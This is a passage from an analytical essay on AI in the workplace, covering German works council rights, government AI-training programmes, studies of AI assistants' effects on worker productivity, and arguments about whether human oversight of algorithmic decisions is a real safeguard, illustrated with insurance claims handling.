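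Senatori's point is fair, but a joint process needs staff representatives. Insurers without any have nobody to hold these talks with, and those with strong ones would probably have held the talks anyway. The agreement probably does the most good in between, at insurers that have representatives but had not thought to consult them about software.

### What a German works council can refuse

German law gives workers' representatives a right to refuse. In any company with at least five employees, staff can elect a works council, and they do so every four years, according to the metalworkers' union IG Metall. The council's powers over AI range from a right to read documents to something close to a veto. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, goes through them section by section. For the claims software, the main ones are these:

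- The employer must give the council the necessary documents throughout the project, and must explain the plan early enough for the council to be heard before anyone settles it.
- The council can bring in an outside expert at the employer's cost. The law firm Freshfields notes that AI is one of the cases in which the Works Constitution Act deems such an expert necessary.
- The employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. It also needs agreement on rules for how staff use AI, and on effects on health and safety.
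- It needs agreement on AI-based principles for assessing staff, and on AI-supported guidelines for selecting them, for instance when deciding whom to make redundant.

If the employer and the council can't agree on a matter that needs the council's consent, a conciliation committee decides, and its ruling can replace that consent. If the employer bypasses the council, the council can ask a labour court to stop a rollout or suspend a system already running. A court may also find that employees had no duty to follow instructions based on the system.

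The most useful of these powers concerns surveillance, and it covers much more than its wording suggests. Südwesttextil's *Betriebliche Mitbestimmung modernisieren*, a statement from textile employers in south-west Germany, complains that courts can apply it to a system merely because the system is technically capable of monitoring staff, whatever the employer intended. Mondaq's *Koalitionspaket Juli 2026*, a legal summary, concludes that nearly all IT systems are covered. The claims software times every decision the handler makes, so the insurer needs the council's agreement even if it bought the software only to value pipes.

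This gives the council a bargaining position on everything else, such as training hours or the layout of the screen. In *Was bedeuten die Regierungspläne?*, an interview in the left-wing daily junge Welt, the co-determination specialist Cosimo-Damiano Quinto calls the monitoring right the only hurdle that still stops companies from carrying out their AI plans without substantial negotiation. It is odd that the council's leverage depends so much on whether the software records data about staff. If the software valued claims badly but recorded nothing about staff, the council would have much less to refuse, although the handler's job would be just as bad and the policyholders worse off.

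The council also can't veto most job losses. If the insurer plans to cut a large part of the department, it must negotiate with the council over whether and how to do so, but the council can't force an agreement on either question. It can force a social plan, which compensates workers for their losses.

Most German workers have no works council. The dpa-AFX news agency report *Arbeitgeber* (2026) cites a study by an employer-friendly institute that found councils in only 7% of establishments, mostly in large companies. Councils represent one private-sector employee in three, down from one in two in 1996. Some of the workers most closely managed by software may find it hardest to elect a council. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* describes regional court rulings, including one from Cologne in March 2025, that a delivery area with no local management can't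 have its own council because instructions from an app don't count as management.

Proposals from the union side try to fix two of these weaknesses. Quinto wants co-determination to begin at the planning stage, because councils now often negotiate over a system the company has already chosen. Ernesto Klengel, a labour lawyer at the foundation of Germany's trade union confederation, argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that councils do what they can but that standards set above company level will become indispensable. Such standards would help the handler whose employer has no council. They would also spare several hundred councils from each having to assess the same product with little time and an outside expert.

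### Does consulting workers change anything?

*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) has some of the best data on this for German companies. It draws on telephone surveys of 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, with 160 taking part in both. Every company had a works council, and the sample excluded small businesses. A manager answered at each company, and a works council member, usually the chair, also answered at 224 companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025.

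Legal rights are a poor guide to how much say the councils have in practice. In 2025, 53% of them had taken part in introducing new technology and 44% in monitoring its use, but only 35% in planning it. Roughly half reported no real involvement at any stage. The researchers describe two worlds of co-determination, an unhappy one of which is where councils have to fight repeatedly for rights the law already guarantees them.

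In companies that involved their works council, ordinary employees also tended to have more say, and employees' acceptance of AI was higher. Supporters of consultation like to quote this finding, which comes from the first survey, but the 2026 paper gives no figure for its size. It is also a correlation, and consultation might add nothing. A company whose managers get on with their staff is more likely to consult them and more likely to have staff who trust its new software. Managers may also consult more readily about a harmless scheduling tool than about one that will cause a dispute.

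Between the two years, the share of works council members who saw high acceptance of AI among employees rose from 28% to 40%, and the share who saw it among managers rose from 15% to 25%. The involvement of councils and employees hardly changed over the same period, and the differences were not statistically significant. Something other than consultation must therefore have produced most of the rise, and the researchers suspect it was people's own experience with chatbots. Consultation may still raise acceptance, but acceptance can also rise a great deal without any extra consultation.

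A survey in which every company has a works council also cannot show what effect a council has. To separate cause from selection, researchers would need companies that began to consult for reasons unrelated to their own attitudes, for example because a new law covered firms above a certain size and not those just below it. An insurer could also run its own test by giving handlers a say in the software's design at a random half of its offices. It should then measure error rates, sick leave and resignations as well as acceptance. The first three would be much more informative, because handlers may accept a tool that undervalues kitchens, and very high acceptance could itself be a symptom of automation bias.

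The survey is better evidence on whether councils are getting equipped to use their rights. The number of companies with a specific AI agreement rose from 4 to 31, and from 2 to 12 among those surveyed twice, so a change in the sample doesn't explain the rise. The share of council members who felt they had enough information to understand the AI in use rose from 25% to 37%. But only 17% of councils had used their right to an outside expert, and half had done nothing to build up knowledge of AI.

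### The objection from speed, and from outsiders

In September 2026, according to dpa-AFX, Germany's national employers' confederation complained that co-determination "dangerously" slows the introduction of new equipment. It wants deadlines, and the power for employers to act alone in urgent cases until a dispute is settled. Südwesttextil proposes giving works councils two weeks to make a first reasoned response. The governing coalition is sympathetic. In its programme of 2 July 2026, it promises to make introducing software and updates simpler and quicker, in line with works councils' rights, and it has invited employers and unions to propose how.

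The law firm Covington warns employers that conciliation proceedings often delay projects substantially, and it has no obvious reason to exaggerate to its own clients. Self-learning systems make the problem worse, because a provider may issue a new version every few weeks, and a council that has to approve each one will either delay the updates or stop examining them.

Still, co-determination hasn't prevented adoption. In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's sample, where every firm had a council, the share of companies using AI in regular operations rose from 50% to 62% in a single year. Without firms that lack councils for comparison, we can't tell how much councils slowed adoption, if at all. Companies also cause part of the delay themselves, as when an insurer provokes a dispute by signing a contract before informing its council. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements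 in Germany* (2026), written for personnel directors, advises them to involve councils early and to draft agreements for categories of AI use, which still apply when a particular tool is replaced. Quinto, from the opposite side, also wants councils involved early. This seems a better answer to constant updates than letting employers act first and consult later, since little is left to decide once claims handlers have worked with a system for three months.

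Another worry is that participation protects people who already have jobs. A works council answers to current staff, and job applicants and policyholders have no vote. If the software is more accurate alone than with a claims handler, a council that insisted on a handler's approval for every payment would protect jobs but give customers less accurate payouts. Supporters of shared decisions should concede this and limit their demands. Workers have a strong claim to decide on monitoring, workload, training and the design of their own tasks, but a much weaker one to decide how accurate an insurance payout should be.

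German law already draws roughly that line by leaving the basic business decision to the employer, a principle Südwesttextil wants to preserve. The job figures also suggest that works councils don't prevent job cuts. Among companies that had works councils and saw productivity gains from AI, 40% of managers reported using the gains to cut staff. More reported using the time saved to improve products and reduce errors (82%) or to cut overtime (70%).

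Delay can also leave workers worse off. Many already use chatbots in private and informally at work. If an insurer and its council spend a year negotiating over an approved tool, some handlers will meanwhile paste claims into an unapproved one, without the training or the limits on monitoring that the council was seeking.

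## The view that wide access to AI tools and skills serves workers best

The handlers who paste claims into an unapproved chatbot while their insurer negotiates have already shown that they want AI tools. Supporters of wide access think employers and governments should act on that demand. They would give the whole department a capable, approved tool now, teach people to use it on the job, and redesign the screens later, once everybody knows what the software does well. Ministers in Britain, Singapore and the United States have backed versions of this policy since 2025.

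The argument for wide access is that AI should benefit people, which it can't do if only large companies have it. In Singapore, 62.5% of larger firms used AI in 2024, against 14.5% of small and medium-sized ones, according to the digital ministry's factsheet *National AI Impact Programme* (MDDI, 2026). A handler at a small broker without AI has nothing to practise on, so even a good course won't teach her much. Singapore's manpower minister, Tan See Leng, compares AI to a language that people learn through "consistent use" (The Star, *Singaporeans to receive free premium AI subscriptions from second half of 2026*, 2026).

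Another argument for wide access is about equality. Earlier waves of office software mostly helped people who were already well educated. A language model can help a weak writer produce a decent letter, or help a new handler notice some of what a colleague with twenty years' experience would have noticed. If language models do help in these ways, holding tools back to protect workers harms the least skilled most.

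### What governments fund, and what they count

*Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transition*, the OECD's Principle 2.4, recommends that governments equip people to use AI systems effectively, ensure a fair transition for workers, and promote safe, good-quality jobs while aiming to have the benefits "broadly and fairly shared". Ensuring a fair transition involves talks with employers and unions, training throughout working life, and support for people who lose their jobs. A government could teach many people to write prompts and still do little towards the last two aims.

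Britain intends to train ten million workers in AI skills by 2030. In January 2026 it gave every adult free access to foundation courses made by companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft. The courses take under 20 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government signs more partners to boost AI skills across the country*.

The government measures success by completed courses. DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer from the science and technology department, gave a total of 1,001,147 since June 2025. By June 2026 the total had passed 1.7 million, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. A person who completes five courses adds five to the total, which also includes advanced courses in machine learning engineering and courses taken by the partner companies' own employees. The department won't publish a breakdown,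 citing commercial sensitivity. The online hub that lists the courses had 65,965 registered learners in April 2026, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, Patel (2026) recalls an earlier British failure, a pandemic-era scheme that counted some courses as complete after a user had looked at the material for three minutes. She also reports that around 60% of the new hub's courses charge a fee, although the foundation courses are free.

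More money goes on getting companies to adopt AI. A package of over £200 million in June 2026 included £100 million for a scheme that matches British firms with British AI and gives them some help with skills. The department assumes that training will lead each of the ten million workers to produce 1% more, which it estimates would be worth over £7.5 billion a year. It rightly calls the figure highly uncertain, since the 1% is a guess.

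Singapore's programme is smaller and more specific. It aims to support 10,000 firms over three years and to make 100,000 workers "AI bilingual", meaning fluent in AI as well as in their own profession, beginning with accountants and lawyers. Small firms can get grants towards tools from an approved list. From the second half of 2026, people who take selected courses also get six months of premium AI tools free. This offer is the purest version of the access view, because learners get the tools as well as the training. However, the headline targets are still numbers of participants.

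American policy is mostly voluntary. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) published a framework for AI literacy, and in March it launched a course by text message, with seven daily modules of under ten minutes each. Organisations that receive federal training money can ignore the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026). In June the department also offered grants to retrain people who have lost their jobs. Applicants normally have to point to a local event such as a mass layoff, but for these grants the department accepts the economic upheaval from AI as the event, even if the layoffs did not involve AI. The grants aim to get people back into work, which is a much better test of a programme than whether people finished it.

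### Do less skilled workers gain most?

The best-known evidence that AI tools help workers comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat from small American businesses. A software firm built an assistant on GPT-3, an early language model, and trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. It suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents gained access gradually in 2020 and 2021, so the researchers could compare the change in each agent's results with the change among colleagues who didn't have it yet.

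Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth didn't get significantly more productive, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The researchers think the software passed on the habits of the best agents, which would explain why those agents gained little from it.

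Managers decided who got the assistant first, and they may have favoured strong agents. But the gains were at least as large when the researchers used the date a whole team first got access instead of each agent's own date, and a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

The researchers used outages of the assistant, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, to test whether agents had learned anything from it. During outages, agents who had worked with it finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. Agents were much faster in outages after three months of use, but not after one. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

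This evidence is encouraging but weak. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. Agents were only 10% to 15% faster than before when the assistant was working, so it would be strange if they had really saved more time without it. Chats during outages may have been easier. The researchers also knew only how long these chats lasted, not which ones ended in a solution, so an agent who had learned to give wrong answers quickly would do well on their measure.

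A later field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), had less favourable results. The assistant improved agents' interactions with customers without resolving more of the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents.

People who work in the same call centre tend to have similar schooling, because the employer selected them. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, and divided them by education. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further course. Each person got an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, with a short report attached, and had to work out the cause and reply with a solution.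 Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

Scores are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. Without AI, the better educated scored 0.548 higher than the less educated. With it, the less educated improved by 1.242 and the better educated by 0.834, so the gap shrank to 0.139, about a quarter of what it had been. Less educated people with AI scored well above better educated people without it. About 13% of the group that was supposed to work without AI seem to have used it anyway, so the true effects may be larger.

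Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant, including one in which the boss, who hadn't read the email, asked what had gone wrong. Among less educated people, those who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't, by 0.171. Better educated people did about the same either way. So the assistant did no harm on average and may have helped a little. But the researchers decline to call this learning, and the questions came minutes after the task, covered the same café and didn't require anyone to solve a new problem alone.

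Averages also hide a difference between heavy users of the assistant who spent longer than usual on the task and those who rushed it. The two groups sent equally good emails, so an employer who looked only at the emails could not have told them apart. But on the later questions the slower group scored 0.732 and the faster group 0.065, both relative to people who had used little help and little time. Nobody assigned people to be slow, so the slower group may just have been more conscientious.

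Cruces and colleagues list other studies that fit the levelling pattern, including one in which weaker management consultants gained 43% and stronger ones 17%. They also list several that don't. Among more than 160,000 software developers, the gains went mainly to the experienced ones. When researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, the stronger ones gained and the weaker ones lost money. The results may differ because a support agent has to respond to a familiar problem, while an entrepreneur has to decide which plausible idea to spend her savings on. If so, AI helps weak performers more when the hard part is producing an answer than when it is choosing between answers.

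### Higher output need not reach workers

Levelling also gives employers less reason to pay for experience, if a newcomer can match a colleague with six months' experience after only two. An insurer whose handlers get through 15% more claims can raise wages, cut premiums, employ fewer handlers or keep the profit, and wide access to tools does nothing to make it raise wages.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or the firm's later hiring. Managers told them that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, so agents who resolved more chats may well have earned more, though higher targets could have ended that gain.

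Critics can also point to the national accounts, which record the share of a country's income that goes to employees as pay and benefits. A fall in that share would not by itself show that AI caused it. The share also depends on profits, rents and the mix of industries, and it can fall while pay rises. If pay rises from 50 to 52 while total income rises from 100 to 105, workers have more money but a smaller share. To attribute the fall to AI, economists would need to show that the share fell further in industries that adopted AI heavily than in similar ones that didn't.

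Supporters of access reply that AI skills already raise wages. The British government cites International Monetary Fund research that associates these skills with 7.5% to 8% higher pay within the same occupation. But scarce skills pay more partly because they are scarce, and the policy is to teach AI skills to ten million people. It also seems unlikely that the workers in that research got their skills from a 20-minute course.

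Using AI is no more certain to give workers free time than to raise their pay. The American text-message course opens by asking people what they would do with five spare hours a week. Early evidence suggests that most workers aren't gaining those hours, and some software developers say their work has become more intense because AI does the easy parts, according to KIOS's *The Labor Department wants to teach you to use AI more* (2026), an NPR story.

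The access view can still be defended against these objections if its supporters adopt the rest of Principle 2.4, including talks with unions and support for people who lose their jobs. Access to tools is compatible with bargaining, which is easier when there is a 15% gain to bargain over than when there is none.

### Who gets trained, and in what

Most available figures count courses or countries, so it is hard to say how many workers have had any AI training. Of 21 OECD members surveyed, 14 pay for AI-specific training, and only seven of those aim any of it at general AI literacy. Government research reported in Learning News' *Government expands AI training to reach 10 million UK workers* found that only 21% of British workers felt confident using AI at work.

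Older workers, migrants and people with few qualifications take part much less in training in general, because of cost, lack of time or bad memories of school. OECD slides on adult learning put participation at 54% for people with higher education, 35% for those who finished secondary school and 19% for those who didn't. So the people who gained most from the assistant in Argentina are less likely to take a course. If take-up of AI follows the same pattern, the well educated could end up further ahead, however much the tool helps those who use it. Cruces and colleagues warn that unequal adoption could cancel or reverse the levelling they found.

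Targeted schemes exist but are small. In November 2026 the British government gave four projects in Barnsley a total of just over £800,000 to train groups including care workers, builders and women returning to work, according to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026).

The courses mostly teach people to get more out of AI. *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026) lists four skills in the British benchmark: understanding the risks, writing prompts, reading simple dashboards and automating routine tasks. The American framework is better on paper, because "evaluating AI outputs" is one of its five content areas, according to the National Law Review's *New DOL Guidance Encourages Employer ‘AI Literacy’ Training*. The text-message course also tells people to check what AI produces, but it then links to a video that suggests asking a chatbot whether a foraged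 mushroom is safe to eat.

Training people to produce more with AI differs from training them to judge its output. A claims handler can learn in an afternoon to have software summarise an invoice and draft a polite letter. To learn to judge its valuations, she would have to work through fifty old claims, some with wrong figures, say which ones she would change, and then find out whether she was right. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing the Colorado Applied AI Workforce Initiative* (2026) proposes similar training, including practice in testing outputs and explaining where human judgement is still necessary. Carmi, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'*, would go further and teach workers their rights, how to negotiate over AI, and when not to use it. The EU's AI literacy duty leaves employers free to teach almost any mixture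 of these.

Nearly all the evidence for wide access concerns output. In the call centre, after a single three-hour training session, the agents who followed the assistant most closely gained close to 25%, and those who followed it least gained 10%. A manager who wanted more output would therefore have reason to teach agents to follow it more often. In Argentina, 64% of the people who used the assistant pasted its full text into their answers, and on average it helped them. Neither study was designed to measure whether people would notice when the software was wrong, and workers who have learned that following it gets better results have little reason to check for errors.

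## The view that human oversight is often a false safeguard

Sceptics expect workers to stop checking good software. They attribute this to the difficulty of overseeing it, which they think few people can do well, rather than to laziness or poor training. A rule that requires oversight may then do harm, because everyone else assumes that somebody is checking.

### Bainbridge's ironies

This argument is older than self-learning systems. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*. She noticed that engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, which usually meant watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

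Taking over from an automated system is harder than running the plant by hand all day. A practised operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, but one who has only watched for months tends to overcorrect, which makes the process swing back and forth. The operator then can't tell whether the fault or their own handling is causing the swings. Operators usually have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, so they need more skill than normal at a time when lack of practice has reduced it.

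Watching an automatic system is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to check that a system is working well when it was installed because it does the job better than they do.

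Much of this carries over to the claims desk. A box marked "I have reviewed this valuation" has the same weakness as the operator's log, and a handler who is out of practice will have to value claims herself when the software can't. Oversight is harder on the claims desk in one respect, because a plant has alarms and nothing alerts the handler when a payout is £600 too low. It is easier in others, because software that is wrong one time in ten gives her plenty of errors to find, and she doesn't have to act within seconds. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The time pressure on the claims desk comes from the insurer, which could remove it.

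Bainbridge didn't want to remove people either. She suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator, and designing automatic systems so that their failures are obvious. She pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. An insurer will be tempted to do the opposite and cut training as the software improves. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes her idea further, arguing that engineers wrongly treat variation in how people work as a liability, when few of their solutions would work without it.

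### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) criticises lawmakers much as Bainbridge criticised engineers. He collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does, and 14 stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the word.

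His first objection is that people can't perform the function these policies give them. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official click "approve". Officials with real discretion often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently detained defendants whom software had recommended releasing before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Explanations are a common remedy, but several studies found that they made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong.

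The second objection is that requiring human oversight helps agencies justify software they shouldn't be using. Green's best example is a 2016 case, *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court worried about errors and bias in the scores but allowed judges to consider them in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have got the same one without the score. If a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge, and if it may, the court's worries about errors still apply. Green thinks an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

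He doesn't propose to let algorithms run unsupervised. He would move the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to go through these steps before using an algorithm in important decisions:

1. It checks whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. Green puts police facial recognition in this category.
2. It considers how much the decision depends on individual circumstances, and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone if discretion matters a lot and the algorithm is poor. The algorithm can do most of the work in the reverse case. In between, people decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.
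3. It tests people and algorithm together, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it, and plans how to monitor them afterwards.
4. It publishes its reasons, and the public or an elected body has to approve them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way.

The third step is the most important. Green found no policy that required such a test before adoption, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require one for overseers either. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also calls for continuous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that oversight without such assessment could leave people worse off.

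One problem with Green's scheme is that it tests the new method much more strictly than the existing one. Unaided officials are prejudiced and inconsistent too, and Green cites evidence that algorithms can outperform them on accuracy, fairness and consistency. If a job centre spends two years proving that its software works, its officials keep using the old, untested method on clients in the meantime. A fairer scheme would test the current method in the same way.

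Some of Green's evidence favours oversight. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm helps staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, an evaluation found that staff overrode many of its errors. Green also reports that people can do better if they write down a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. The studies he cites predate current language models, and many concern simple risk scores. They are therefore good evidence against assuming that oversight works, but much weaker evidence that it can't be made to work.

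### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest worker, such as its overseer, can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. She called this worker a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the worker similarly absorbs blame, which protects the system and the reputation of those who built it.

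One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks but had kept the reactor running. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

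Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but he and the department's other leaders had chosen to use it.

Elish doesn't treat the workers as innocent. The operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse, and the Detroit detective could have checked for an alibi. Supporters of oversight can add that they never wanted responsibility without control, which is why the AI Act requires employers to give overseers competence, authority and support. That is a good answer in principle, but when a wrong payout comes to light, the insurer's record will show the handler's name and probably not that she had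 ninety seconds. If insurers had to log the time and information available for each decision, it would be much harder to blame her unfairly.

### An override button in Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's public job centres began to use software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. It scored 24 items. Eight came from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and people in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, could apply for almost none.

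Counsellors could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Lack of awareness doesn't explain this, since 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once.

Counsellors had good reasons not to change the result. They had to justify any change in writing, and they saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. Interviews that December lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

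The software would have had to be right almost always to justify such a low rate, and that isn't plausible. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the software's designers had misconceived a basic variable and fitted the formula to assumptions they had made in advance. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

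Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly, so the case isn't simple automation bias. Some worked around it unseen, which they could do through the answers they entered. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor recorded homeless people under "too much competition" or a similar heading. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Staff were influencing the outcome, but unemployed people couldn't see which answers the counsellor ticked and had no procedure for appealing against the profile.

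This weakens both sides of the argument. Anyone who counted overrides would have wrongly concluded that the software was deciding nearly everything. But the counsellors were not a reliable safeguard either, because their hidden judgement could harm people as easily as help them.

Outside institutions provided the checks that worked. A digital rights foundation forced the ministry, partly through the courts, to publish the questions and scoring rules. The state auditor found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set out in law what data the tool could use, and the government then decided to abolish it by December 2019. This supports Green's preference for institutions over individual overseers, although the process took about five years.

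Supporters of oversight can also draw on the Polish case. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, attributes the way staff supervised it to four influences: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Governments and managers control most of these. A job centre could have dropped the warning, allowed twenty minutes for an interview and added homelessness to the list, though nobody knows how much this would have improved the counsellors' decisions.

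### Is "human-centred" only a slogan?

Another charge is that the vocabulary rules nothing out. Used loosely, the phrase "human in the loop" describes the Polish system 100% of the time. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) accepts that the phrase fits some settings, but argues that it does not fit the decision systems that dominate today and that careless use of it hides what the person really does. The title is modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how green they are.

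*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) argues that AI is necessarily human-centred because it always stands in some relation to human thinking, so the label doesn't distinguish one kind of AI from another. It proposes asking instead whether a tool displaces, enhances or replaces human mental work, and treats displacement as harmful, enhancement as beneficial and replacement as neutral.

The charge is fair against a company that calls itself human-centred and does nothing more. An insurer with no claims handlers left could use that label, and so could one that overworks its handlers.

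But "fair pay" is just as vague, and unions have still used it to win specific increases. Once an employer has publicly accepted the principle, its staff can ask what it has changed as a result. The useful test is whether the employer can name something profitable it gave up, such as ranking handlers by speed. Harcourt (2026) replies differently in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, arguing that a serious ethical response must do more than attack superficial labels, and that criticism of AI can itself become a way to hide our own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

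### When the veto does the damage

The most uncomfortable charge is that a human veto can harm the people it is meant to protect. Lawmakers had defended judges' discretion as a way to protect defendants from faulty scores, but when a judge overruled software that recommended release, the defendant went to jail. Claims handlers also harm policyholders, on a smaller scale, when they spoil good valuations more often than they correct bad ones. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

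Part of the reply is that "better" depends on what the software measures. A pretrial score predicts risk but leaves out other things a judge has to weigh, so a judge who departs from it isn't necessarily making an error. This reply is strong for sentencing but weak for burst pipes, where the right answer is roughly the cost of the repair. Green accepts that too much human involvement could lower the quality of decisions when they need little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy.

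Supporters of oversight can also answer that the right to a hearing is worth some loss of accuracy. That is reasonable, but they should say how much accuracy they would give up, since a defendant jailed for a month because of a bad override may not value the hearing much.

A better answer might be to restrict the veto. The supermarket chain could let its recruiter add applicants to the interview list but not remove anyone the software ranked highly. She could then add the woman who spent four years nursing her father, and at worst the chain would hold a few unnecessary interviews. This works less well for insurance. Handlers who could only raise payouts would never underpay anyone by overriding the software, but they would make some payouts too generous, and other customers would pay for that through higher premiums.

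### What would prove the sceptics wrong

The view that people can't oversee software can be tested. An insurer could randomly assign claims to the software alone, to handlers alone, or to handlers who see the software's figure and can change it. A surveyor who didn't know which group each claim came from would then value a sample. If handlers with the software valued claims more accurately than the software alone, at a normal workload and after a year of use, the sceptics would be wrong about that team. Similar results in hiring, welfare and medicine would refute the general view.

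An easier test is to plant wrong figures, then count how many the handlers catch and how many correct figures they make wrong. This has to be done sparingly, since Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

Elish's claim needs different evidence, namely what happened to people after failures. It would look much weaker if employers and regulators regularly held executives and software firms responsible when the overseer had too little time or information. A handful of famous accidents can't show how often this happens, because researchers may have chosen them for their unjust outcomes.

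Green's second objection is that some uses are unjust however well they work, and that better oversight would make them harder to oppose. Accuracy trials would not settle this, because someone who objects to police facial recognition on principle would still object if officers caught every false match.

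## Do people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone?

Police facial recognition may be wrong in principle, but few people would say that about software that values burst pipes. There the main issue is whether the handler's checking produces more correct payouts, and a little arithmetic shows how good she has to be. It takes four numbers:

- p is the chance that the software's figure is right.
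- d is the chance that she spots a wrong figure.
- c is the chance that she then replaces it with the right one.
- f is the chance that she overrules a figure that was right.

The pair gets a claim right if the software was right and she left it alone, or if the software was wrong and she noticed and fixed the error. Its accuracy is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)dc. The software alone scores p, so checking helps only if she fixes more claims than she spoils, which means (1 − p)dc must be greater than pf.

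Suppose she spots half of the wrong figures (d = 0.5) and fixes four in five of those (c = 0.8). The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims.

| Software alone | Share of good figures she overrules | Claims she mends | Claims she spoils | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 40 | 18 | 92.2% |
| 90% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 2% | 4 | about 20 | 97.4% |

The handler has the same skills in the first and third rows, but her checking helps in one and does harm in the other. With software that is 90% accurate, she can overrule up to 4.4% of correct figures before her checking does more harm than good. With 99% accurate software, the limit is 0.4%. Even if she fixed every error, overruling 2% of correct figures would reduce 99% accuracy to 98%. A more accurate AI therefore needs an overseer who is better at telling correct figures from wrong ones, but it also gives her fewer errors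 to practise on.

d and f tend to rise together. If her manager tells her to be more suspicious, she will catch more errors and also overrule more good figures. She improves the result only by getting better at telling errors from good figures, or by leaving alone any claim where she knows nothing the software doesn't. The formula also counts a £5 mistake the same as a £5,000 one. If she catches the large errors and spoils other figures by small amounts, her checking may be worth keeping even when it lowers the score.

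### The experiments up to 2023

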